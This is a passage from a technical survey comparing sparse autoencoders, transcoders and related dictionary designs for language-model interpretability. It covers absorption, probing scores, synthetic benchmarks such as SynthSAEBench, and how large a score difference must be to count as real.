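The skip transcoder has the highest probing score in nine of the sixteen layers shown. Its average over these layers is about three points higher than the SAE's on Pythia-160M and one point higher on Llama, but about three points lower on Gemma. Its advantage in later layers is clear on Pythia-160M but absent on Gemma, where the SAE scores about four points higher at layers 14 and 18. On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder averages 68.1, compared with 67.1 for the SAE and 70.0 for the skip transcoder.

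The Gemma result is especially surprising because those SAEs explain only 17–22% of the variance in the MLP's output, compared with 67–82% for the skip transcoders.

On absorption, the SAE has the lower score in eleven of the eighteen layers tested, but the swings from layer to layer are larger than any consistent difference between the designs. On Llama, the SAEs' scores range from 0.1 to 82.6 and the skip transcoders' from 4.7 to 75.1. On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder scores 15.6 at layer 6 and 82.9 at layer 8. Averaged over layers, the two designs are within about 1.5 points of each other on Llama and on Gemma, and the SAE is about nine points better on Pythia-160M.

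The paper does not define its ± values. They are probably standard deviations across the 26 letters, since the absorption test finds main latents for each letter separately and the probing scores have no such values. The entry of 0.1 ± 0.4 fits this reading. If one letter scored 2% and the other 25 scored zero, the mean would be 0.08 and the standard deviation 0.39, which round to these figures. On this reading, a value of ± 20 means that absorption is far higher for some letters than for others in the same dictionary. It does not show how much the score would change if someone retrained the dictionary.

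Nor does a score near zero guarantee good letter latents, since the formula ignores false positives.

### Why these scores don't compare with SAEBench's

A skip transcoder's 28.6% absorption and the Matryoshka dictionary's 5% don't establish which design is better, because the two were trained differently and for three other reasons.

Probing uses only a dictionary's encoder, and each design's encoder receives a different vector. A residual-stream SAE receives everything the model has computed so far for a token, while an MLP-output SAE receives only what one MLP adds to this. If the MLP adds nothing about the language of a text, its output may be a poor place to look for French, however good the dictionary is. A transcoder receives the MLP's input, which carries the contents of the residual stream, but training encourages it to keep only what the MLP uses. Paulo and colleagues were surprised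 by how well it did. Its richer input may partly explain its results against MLP-output SAEs, and those results don't show how it would compare with a residual-stream SAE.

Absorption scores depend on the decoder because the formula multiplies each latent's decoder direction by the direction of the letter probe. A transcoder's decoder directions describe what the MLP writes, so a latent could fire on exactly the words that begin with S but write something else, such as information about the next word. The formula would not count that latent as a detector of S.

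The skip transcoder's bypass is a further complication because it can write part of the letter direction without any latent, and the formula counts only latents. Paulo's team point out that adding the identity matrix to the bypass turns a skip transcoder into a dictionary for the residual stream. This would make the reconstruction targets match, but the latents would still only have to represent the change that the MLP makes, because the bypass would copy the whole input to the output, including any categories in it.

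### A model whose true dictionary is known

All of these tests score latents against labels that people chose, because nobody knows which directions a normal language model uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoid this problem by building a language model with a known dictionary. The model has five layers and is trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active fire on a token, so the MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors out of 8,192, which is the kind of sum an SAE is supposed to recover.

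An SAE and a transcoder were trained on the third layer's MLP, each with 8,192 latents and eight active per token. Each one's score is the cosine similarity between a true output vector and the closest learned direction, averaged over all 8,192 true output vectors.

The transcoder's decoder directions scored 0.709 and the SAE's scored 0.465. A perfect dictionary would score 1, and 8,192 random directions in the 256-dimensional output space would score about 0.24. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error.

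Korznikov and colleagues then repeated the comparison with other selection rules and sparsity levels, using three random seeds for each.

| Setting | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active latents | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active latents | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active latents | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active latents | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active latents | 0.559 | 0.365 |

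The transcoder scores best in every row, and the scores varied by no more than 0.0002 between seeds. Korznikov's team argue that the transcoder's lead is remarkable because its task is harder. It has to predict a vector from a different input, whereas the SAE receives the vector it has to rebuild.

One argument for the opposite view is that a transcoder can learn directly what makes each neuron fire. In this model, a neuron fires when the dot product of its weights with the MLP's input is among the eight largest, and the transcoder's encoder computes dot products with the same input. The SAE has to work out which eight vectors were summed, with thirty-two times as many candidates as dimensions. A different selection rule would change the details of the match between encoder and neurons, but both would still compute dot products with the same input. An ordinary MLP has no rule that switches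 off all but eight neurons, so the transcoder's advantage could be smaller there.

Matryoshka has the lowest score on both tests, but they measure different things, so this is the worst result on probing and the best on absorption. Its nested loss pushes early latents towards general directions that are useful on many tokens, but the true dictionary may contain only specific directions.

Korznikov's team examined 20 randomly chosen neurons and found that each responds to something a person can name. One fires on "who" and "whom" just after the text introduces a character, which is close to a grammatical category. But another fires on "listen" only where someone does not listen, and a third fires on acts of throwing, with "threw stones" and "threw a newspaper" among its strongest examples. A dictionary that recovered these neurons perfectly would have a latent for "threw" and might have none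 for the past tense. The experiment is good evidence that transcoders can recover an MLP's neurons better than SAEs do, but those neurons need not match the categories a linguist would look for.

### Two further designs from 2026

Yin and Yu replace the fixed activation function with a learned rational function (one polynomial divided by another). All latents share its 18 coefficients and two scale factors. They start from a trained ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK dictionary and fine-tune it on about 20 million tokens. When they start from ReLU, the function develops a smooth jump near zero and ends up resembling JumpReLU.

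Yin and Yu always compare their results with the dictionary they started from. On Pythia-160M, this upgrade cut the reconstruction error of one ReLU dictionary by 75%. On eight of SAEBench's probing tasks, accuracy was 93.71% for a rational dictionary and 93.69% for its ReLU original. These probes use the full dictionary and can combine thousands of latents, so the results show that fine-tuning kept the information the tasks need, but not whether any category has its own latent. Yin and Yu did not study the quality of the latents beyond this check.

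*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) tests two changes. The first, which needs no new dictionary design, removes the parts of an activation that have little average effect on the model's final layer, keeping 1,536 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. Even without an SAE, single coordinates of the trimmed activation did better on SAEBench's probing tasks than single coordinates of the original.

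The other change is a design called the matched filter SAE. It passes the activation through a learned linear map, then uses one unit vector per latent both to detect a feature and to rebuild it. A second linear map converts the result back. An ordinary TopK dictionary instead learns a separate encoder row and decoder direction for each latent.

On SAEBench's probing tasks at layer 12, the matched filter SAE beat SAEBench's own TopK dictionaries and Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries at L0s of 40 and 80, after training on only 29 million tokens. At layer 20, where SAEBench has no dictionaries, it beat Gemma Scope's. Trimming the activation first added little in most settings. On the 113 datasets of sae-probes, the gains over the same baselines were marginal. Noroozi and colleagues could compare their design with only one Matryoshka configuration, which had a width of 32,000 and an L0 of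 40. On sae-probes, that dictionary did as well as the matched filter SAE at layer 12 and better at layer 20.

Their evaluation covers probing, reconstruction and automated interpretability, but not absorption. One might expect the shared vectors to help with absorption, because it requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ. In this design they can differ only by a linear map $G$ that all latents share. Unfortunately, one shared map is enough. In the earlier "children" example, the plural latent has the decoder direction $\mathbf{p}$ and needs the encoder row $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}$, while the "children" latent has the decoder direction $(\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ and needs the row $\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{c}$. The map with

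$$G\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}, \qquad G\mathbf{c} = 3\mathbf{c} - \mathbf{p}$$

produces both rows. A matched filter SAE could therefore represent "children" with full absorption, and its good probing scores give no reason to think that it avoids doing so.

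## Why better reconstruction does not ensure cleaner categories

Researchers have mostly promoted new SAE designs on the strength of their sparsity–reconstruction frontiers. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the gated paper, present their design as a Pareto improvement, which here means better reconstruction at the same L0. Papers rarely spell out why this should matter to someone who wants a latent for the plural, but the reasoning seems to be this:

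1. A language model's activation is a sum of a few features, each with its own direction.
2. The sparsest accurate way to rebuild activations uses those same directions, so a dictionary that reconstructs better at a given L0 has come closer to them.
3. A human category, such as the plural, matches one of those features.
4. Therefore, a design with a better frontier has cleaner latents for categories.

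The argument is attractive because measuring a frontier requires no labelled text.

### Where the rankings differ

In SAEBench's results for Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, designs that reconstruct better do not always have less absorption. Karvonen and colleagues rank the designs by loss recovered, from best to worst, as BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. ReLU also has the most absorption, but Matryoshka, in fifth place, has the least, and P-annealing has less than the gated design, which ranks two places higher.

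At L0 values between 100 and 500, all the designs except P-annealing and ReLU reconstruct about equally well. Matryoshka keeps its advantage on absorption up to an L0 of about 200, so differences in reconstruction can't be the reason for that advantage.

Shi and colleagues point out a similar reversal in models trained on board games, where gated dictionaries recover more of the loss but P-annealed ones do as well or better at providing latents for facts about the board.

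Since the conclusion fails as a general rule, at least one of the premises must be wrong.

### Are the features sparse and linear?

Some features in a model can't be represented by a single direction. Shi and colleagues review work that found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A circle takes up two dimensions, and a dictionary tends to cover it with many latents, each responding to one section. Most of the dictionaries tested on Llama-3.1-8B represented calendar years in this way, with some latents for decades and others for the final digit. Reconstruction of such a feature improves as the dictionary divides it among more latents, so better reconstruction can leave the feature more fragmented.

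Part of each activation may also be dense, which a sparse code would represent badly. One fitted curve for Gemma-2-9B in the same survey implies that about 19% of the variance would remain unexplained however wide the dictionary became. This figure is consistent with a dense component, but it is extrapolated beyond the widths anyone has tested.

The circles may not be basic, however, because a model can produce a similar one by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. The plural has only two values, present and absent, so one direction is enough to represent it. The premise could therefore hold for many grammatical categories even if it fails for dates. Researchers can also avoid the dispute by generating artificial activations from sparse linear features and checking whether an autoencoder that reconstructs the activations well also recovers those features.

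### Does the best code use the true directions?

Classical theory gives this step some support. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, mention a theorem on when a sparse code is unique. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in a dictionary. If an activation has an exact code with $k$ active directions, and

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

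then no other code in that dictionary is as sparse. With $\mu = 0.15$ the limit is about 3.8, so the theorem covers at most three active directions, while SAEs typically use dozens. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many codes beyond the limit are still recoverable in practice. But the theorem also takes the dictionary as known, and an SAE has to learn it.

When the dictionary can vary, the sparsest accurate code can be useless. Karvonen and colleagues give the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. It can have a separate latent for every activation the model ever produces, so it reconstructs perfectly with one active latent, and no other dictionary can beat it on the frontier between sparsity and reconstruction. But this dictionary only lists the activations without explaining them. Each latent fires on only one activation, so even the best latent for detecting plurals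 misses nearly all of them.

A weaker version of this problem appears at ordinary widths. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with data from two clusters in a 100-dimensional space, so there are only two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two latents, for penalty weights up to about 7.

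Comparing designs at the same width prevents a dictionary from winning just by being larger, but it does not rule out absorption, which lowers L0 at a fixed width without reducing reconstruction accuracy. For example, a latent that represents everything about the word "children", including that it is plural, is a small step towards a dictionary that just lists activations.

### SynthSAEBench: a test with known features

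*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates data from 16,384 features that are sparse and linear by construction. The features have nearly random directions in a 768-dimensional space, and the generator produces each activation in four steps.

1. It draws the features that fire. Their probabilities range from 0.4 for the most common to 0.0005 for the rarest, and weak correlations link them.
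2. It enforces a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire at once.
3. It draws a strength for each active feature and scales a child's strength by its parent's.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to a constant offset.

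An average activation has about 34 active features. The feature directions overlap because there are far more features than dimensions, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, on the assumption that real language models also represent more features than any SAE has latents.

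The benchmark measures recovery in two ways. Direction match, which the paper calls the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent with a different true feature so as to make the total similarity as large as possible. It then averages over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)} \big|\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big| ,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the true direction of feature $i$, and both have length one. Firing F1 treats each latent as a detector of the feature whose direction is closest to its own. It compares the activations on which the latent fires with those on which the feature is present, and averages the F1 over all latents. This is close to the definition of a clean single latent, except that the categories belong to the generator and not to a linguist.

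Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit dictionaries at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per value. Matryoshka had the best direction match and a peak firing F1 of about 0.88, although its reconstruction was poor. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but recovered the features badly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly on all measures.

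Supervised linear probes trained on the same activations reached a mean F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97. The activations therefore contain nearly all the information needed to detect these features, so failures to detect them come from the dictionary.

The dictionary's narrow width is unlikely to explain the errors in when latents fire. In a follow-up post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, ran a series of experiments on the benchmark and raised the F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 without adding latents. Direction match improved less, from 0.78 to 0.84. It reached only about 0.87 even when a decoder of the same width was trained on the true feature strengths, which is equivalent to giving the dictionary a perfect encoder. Training for reconstruction thus moved the directions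 away from the true ones even when the latents fired exactly when they should. A likely reason is feature hedging, in which a narrow dictionary can reduce its error by adding some of a missing feature to the latents that tend to fire with it.

### How far to trust the synthetic result

Matryoshka's lead on SynthSAEBench may come partly from a match between its nested lengths and the benchmark's data. The lengths are 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096, and the first three equal the numbers of features at the top three levels of the data's trees. Nobody could match a Matryoshka dictionary to a language model this way, because the model's hierarchy is unknown. An exact match isn't essential, since Matryoshka also led when the trees were deeper and each parent had only two children, but that version of the data was still strongly hierarchical.

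In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data with no hierarchy among features, and Matryoshka had no such advantage. The data contain 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Each dictionary had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so its width and sparsity matched the data. When some features were much more common than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka all explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

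Four dictionaries with equal width, target L0 and explained variance differed about fivefold in how many features they recovered, which is a clear counterexample to ranking by reconstruction. The result is weaker evidence against the idea that the best code uses the true directions, because all four dictionaries left 29% of the variance unexplained, and three of them may have failed to find a better solution. In an easier version where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200.

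In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. They started each decoder direction at random and kept its cosine similarity with that starting point at 0.8 or higher. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can then reach a similarity of at most 0.6 with it. These restricted dictionaries explained only about 6% less variance than fully trained versions of the same designs, and about as much as a fully trained ReLU dictionary. With more than 70,000 latents, a dictionary can evidently reconstruct well from mostly arbitrary directions.

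Synthetic data can't show which design is best for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the shape of the hierarchy, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to model. They regard the benchmark as a lower bound, where failure is informative because the conditions strongly favour SAEs. Success is less informative, since the methods that raised the F1 to 0.97 have not yet produced a clear improvement on language models. One of them, an encoder that refines its first guess in several steps, seemed to break on language models at its original setting. The synthetic data also contains no words, so a dictionary that recovered every synthetic feature perfectly might still have no latent for the plural in English text.

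### Matching pursuit: better reconstruction, worse latents

The matching-pursuit SAE is a useful test of the frontier argument because it improves reconstruction by changing only how latents are selected. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, adapted it from an older algorithm for sparse coding. A TopK encoder scores all latents against the original activation and picks the $k$ best at once. Matching pursuit picks one, subtracts what it explains, and then looks for the latent that best fits the rest. Starting from the residual $\mathbf{r}_0 = \mathbf{x}$, each step computes

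$$l_t = \arg\max_i\; \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_t, \qquad \mathbf{r}_{t+1} = \mathbf{r}_t - (\mathbf{d}_{l_t} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_{l_t} .$$

There is no separate encoder matrix, because the decoder directions also do the detecting. If they have length one, the new residual is at right angles to the direction just chosen, and

$$\|\mathbf{r}_{t+1}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{r}_t\|^2 - (\mathbf{d}_{l_t} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t)^2 ,$$

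so the error can't increase from one step to the next. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this property to explain why matching pursuit's reconstruction keeps improving as it adds latents, which other SAEs don't guarantee.

Costa's team designed the method for hierarchies of features. They expected a general feature and its more specific children to have nearly orthogonal directions, so that subtracting the general one first would make the specific ones easy to find.

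On SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, so fewer dimensions meant more overlap. With more overlap, the other designs explained less of the variance, as expected for a harder problem. Matching pursuit explained more variance, but its direction match and firing F1 fell.

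An encoder that chooses latents one at a time to fit the residual could improve reconstruction by activating latents whose features are absent. Suppose the residual is an arbitrary vector that contains none of the dictionary's features. By a rough calculation, the best fit among 4,096 random directions would still remove about 2% of the residual's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256. A TopK encoder can't choose latents to fit the residual in this way because it selects them all before there is a residual.

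The encoder that Claude developed for the same benchmark had a similar problem. Up to three refinement steps helped. With more than three, the dictionary explained more variance but tracked the true features less well.

Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, found the same pattern on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He compared matching-pursuit, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries with about 32,000 latents at L0 values of 85 and 265. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, followed by BatchTopK and then Matryoshka, and absorption decreased in the same order. Matching pursuit also had the lowest probing scores with both 1 and 16 latents. The comparison is small, and Chanin does not consider it rigorous.

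The high absorption follows from the selection rule, though it is surprising for a method meant to handle hierarchies. In the earlier example, the activation for "children" is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the plural and $\mathbf{c}$ is the rest of the word. Suppose the dictionary has the plural direction $\mathbf{p}$ and the merged direction $(\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$. Their scores on "children" are 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, so matching pursuit picks the merged latent first. This leaves a residual of zero, so the plural latent never fires. A TopK encoder that used the decoder directions as its encoder would activate both latents and reconstruct $2\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, with twice the correct amount of plural. That error would discourage the merged latent, but matching pursuit avoids it by subtracting the merged latent's contribution, so nothing discourages absorption.

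### A wrong L0 gives wrong features

*Sparse but Wrong* argues that it is a mistake to treat L0 as a free choice, because a dictionary whose L0 is below the number of features actually present can reconstruct better with incorrect directions than with correct ones. Users of a frontier plot treat L0 this way when they pick the sparsity they want and then look for the design that reconstructs best at that sparsity.

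We can see why from a toy dictionary that has two latents and may use only one per token. Let $\mathbf{n}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ be orthogonal directions for "noun" and "plural". The activation for "house" is $\mathbf{n}$, for "houses" $\mathbf{n} + \mathbf{p}$, and for "they" $\mathbf{p}$. With the correct directions, the dictionary has to leave out one of the two features on "houses". Now tilt the noun latent by an angle $\theta$ towards the plural, which gives it the direction $\cos\theta\,\mathbf{n} + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{p}$. If the three words are equally common and each latent's strength is its dot product with the activation, the mean squared error is

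$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sin^2\theta + (1 - \sin 2\theta)\big] .$$

The first term is the new error on "house" and the second is the reduced error on "houses". The slope is negative at $\theta = 0$, so even a slight tilt lowers the total error. The minimum is at $\tan 2\theta = 2$, where $\theta$ is about 32 degrees.

| Word | Error with correct directions | Error with the tilted noun latent |
|---|---|---|
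| house | 0 | 0.28 |
| houses | 1 | 0.11 |
| they | 0 | 0 |
| mean | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The tilted latent adds some of the plural component even on "house". It also always scores higher than the plural latent on "houses", so the plural latent fires only on "they" and misses every plural noun, even though the reconstruction is better.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. In one experiment, they used five features, with two active on average, and made the first tend to occur with each of the others. They started a BatchTopK dictionary at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, they gained a negative component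 instead.

A larger experiment had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the correct directions. Researchers relying on a frontier plot would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary. An L0 of 5 produced only mixed latents, while an L0 of 18 produced some mixed latents and many correct ones. Dictionaries learned the correct features when L0 started too high and was gradually lowered to 11, but they never fully recovered when it started too low.

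For real models, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions. In their toy experiments, this average was lowest at the true L0, because latents that mix features share components. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rises sharply once L0 falls below about 200, and k-sparse probing performs best near that L0. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

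An L0 of 200 may be too high a target for single latents that represent a category, since first-letter latents had their best F1 at an L0 between 25 and 100. Probing may peak at a higher L0 because the published curves for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B use 16 latents at a time, and such a probe can still work well when latents fire too often.

This difference reflects a trade-off seen on SynthSAEBench, where recall improves and precision falls as L0 rises, just as they did for first letters. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) adds that direction match on this benchmark stays high at high L0, while firing F1 declines past a clear optimum in most designs. A researcher who wants accurate directions may therefore need a higher L0 than one who wants a latent that fires only on plurals.

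There may be no single correct L0 even within one dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* found signs that, at an L0 of 750, some latents in a BatchTopK dictionary had become cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU dictionaries did much better than BatchTopK on probing at high L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to JumpReLU's separate threshold for each latent.

### Does a category match one feature?

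Even a dictionary with all the model's true features might lack a latent for a category that people care about. In Chanin's example, a model could have separate features for capital and lowercase L but no feature for the letter in general.

A dictionary that recovers a model's features more faithfully could score worse on a category such as the past tense. Suppose a model has one feature for regular past-tense verbs and another for irregular ones, each covering half of the category. In a dictionary that recovered both features perfectly, the best single latent would find only half of the past-tense verbs, for an accuracy of 0.75 on an even mix of members and non-members. A less faithful dictionary that merged the two features into one latent could score 1.

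Chanin's audit of SAEBench probes 35 dictionaries trained on SynthSAEBench for the presence of single features and of combinations of two or three features joined by "and" or "or". For single features, one-latent probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with direction match. For combinations, the correlation was only 0.48, but it rose to 0.87 when the probe could use 16 latents. If many human categories are combinations, a low one-latent score is weak evidence that a dictionary is bad, because a good dictionary may also score low.

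Some categories may be useful enough for a model to represent them in general, and not only as sets of words. For example, English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so a general representation of the plural would help a model predict verbs. This is plausible for number, but it has to be checked for each category.

### What poor reconstruction does tell us

Reconstruction still matters. Karvonen and colleagues call the frontier "necessary but not sufficient", and they are largely right that it is necessary. If a reconstruction leaves out the plural entirely, the dictionary has no working set of latents that writes it. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, the missing features were mostly rare, so rare grammatical categories are probably the most at risk. In work on tracing a model's computations, Shi and colleagues also report that removing the unreconstructed part of the residual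 stream severely disrupted the model's behaviour.

ReLU comes last on both loss recovered and absorption, so it is the clearest case where the frontier correctly predicts a problem. The L1 penalty may contribute to both results. A deficit in loss recovered as large as ReLU's is a good reason to suspect a design, but BatchTopK's smaller lead over Matryoshka is little evidence about which has the better plural latent.

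Even much worse reconstruction doesn't always mean worse probing results. Paulo and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma-2-2B beat skip transcoders on probing despite reconstructing much less accurately.

One reason is that squared error measures how large a part of the activation is, not how much the model uses it. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary that used 593 latents for the highest-variance direction at one site, although this direction had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two.

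A component that explains little variance can also have a large effect on the model's output. In another experiment from their survey, researchers isolated a component that made up only 6–7% of the variance in a model's vectors for various concepts. When they replaced it with another concept's component, that concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest of the vector instead. A dictionary could omit a component that small with little effect on its explained variance. Its loss recovered would be more likely to fall, but only if the model needed the component to predict the test text.

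## How large a score difference must be to count

SAEBench's seven designs score so close together on one-latent probing that chance could account for much of their order. Random choices affect both training (such as the dictionary's initial weights) and scoring (such as which texts the probe learns from). In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin measured how much each source of randomness changes SAEBench's scores, then used synthetic data to check whether the scores reflect a dictionary's actual quality.

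### The same dictionary, scored five times

Chanin ran SAEBench's tests five times, with different random seeds, on a public Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary never changed, so any spread in the results must come from the scoring. Probing with $k = 1$ gave a mean accuracy of 0.722 and a standard deviation of 0.009.

Suppose two dictionaries are equally good and a researcher scores each of them once. If a single score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the two scores has variance $2\sigma^2$. Five runs give only an estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, so Chanin takes the 95% threshold from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

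$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

Two equally good dictionaries would differ by more than the threshold in about 5% of comparisons. With $s = 0.009$, the threshold is 0.035. For sae-probes at $k = 1$, $s$ is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.004. That test averages over 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each probe by cross-validation, so one unlucky sample affects the score less.

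Chanin repeated the exercise on three other public dictionaries. The thresholds below are 3.93 times the published standard deviations. They are rough because those deviations have only one significant digit.

| Dictionary | SAEBench probing: $s$ | Threshold | sae-probes: $s$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
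| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

A published gap shows what this means in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues report one-latent probing scores of 0.721 for BatchTopK and 0.704 for JumpReLU, at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160. The gap of 0.017 is half the single-run threshold. Each figure is an average over three seeds, however, which lowers the bar. For $S$ seeds per dictionary the formula becomes

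$$|\Delta|^{*}_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S} ,$$

or about $2.3\,s$ for three seeds and $1.5\,s$ for five. (Chanin's text gives 1.6 and 1.0, which do not follow from the formula.) With $s = 0.009$ the threshold is 0.020, and the gap still falls short.

The real threshold is probably higher. Korznikov's team found standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.031 across seeds, about three times Chanin's figure, presumably because their seeds changed training as well as scoring. With those values, a three-seed comparison needs a gap of about 0.065, so these scores give no reason to prefer BatchTopK to JumpReLU.

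In the earlier comparison of skip transcoders with SAEs on MLP outputs, only seven of the sixteen layers have a probing gap above the 3.5-point threshold. The skip transcoder scores higher in five of these, and the SAE scores higher in two, both on Gemma. Chanin did not test MLP dictionaries, so the threshold may not fit them exactly.

When a study compares many designs, some differences will exceed even a correct threshold by chance. Seven designs make 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, about one pair would still differ by more than the 95% threshold.

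### Scores during training

Chanin next trained four quite different dictionaries, using BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with $k = 50$ and $k = 100$. All had about 33,000 latents and trained on 1.5 billion tokens, and Chanin scored each one at 28 points during training. On a useful test, scores should differ more between these dictionaries than they jitter from one checkpoint to the next. The spread between dictionaries was 4.2 times the jitter for SAEBench's one-latent probing, 5.4 to 6.6 times for sae-probes (depending on $k$), and 14.2 times for reconstruction error.

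The tests also ranked the dictionaries in broadly similar orders. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders.

Researchers more often compare versions of a single design. To test this case, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested lengths were drawn at random at each training step (one to four), using three random seeds for each variant. The average rank correlation between tests fell to 0.08. Even within SAEBench's probing, the rankings at $k = 1$ and $k = 10$ had a correlation of −0.4.

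Splitting the variance of the scores by source explains the disagreement.

| Test | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench probing, $k = 1$ | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |

In simulations with no real difference between variants, the share of variance attributed to the variant exceeded 5% about a fifth of the time, but exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. SAEBench's probing therefore detected no difference here, while sae-probes detected a small real one. On SAEBench's probing, a different variant also won on each of the three training seeds, but this is weaker evidence than the variance shares because four equal variants would produce three different winners 38% of the time.

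Reconstruction error ranked the four variants in the same order on all three seeds, with the single nested length first. On sae-probes with $k = 5$, the variant with two nested lengths won on every seed. The most repeatable measure in the suite and the most repeatable probing test therefore ranked different dictionaries first. Frontier plots may remain popular partly because they give clear rankings, though they don't measure probing performance.

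Small probing differences between Matryoshka variants, like those Bussmann's team reported, therefore need several training runs per variant before they count for much.

Two other SAEBench tests failed more badly. Both measure how deleting the latents most associated with a category affects a probe. At some settings their scores fell as training continued, and on synthetic data one test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either test.

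### Scores against a known truth

A repeatable score could still measure the wrong thing. On synthetic data, scores from one-latent probing for single features had a rank correlation of 0.70 with direction match. As a control, Chanin probed for features too rare for dictionaries of that width to learn. The correlation for these was 0.01, as it should be, because a dictionary's quality should not affect its score on features it doesn't contain.

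The correlation with firing F1 was much weaker, at 0.31. A probe's cut-off is learned, so it can exclude weak firings on non-members, whereas firing F1 counts them as false positives. Firing F1 is the better measure of whether a single latent is clean, so 0.31 is the more relevant figure here.

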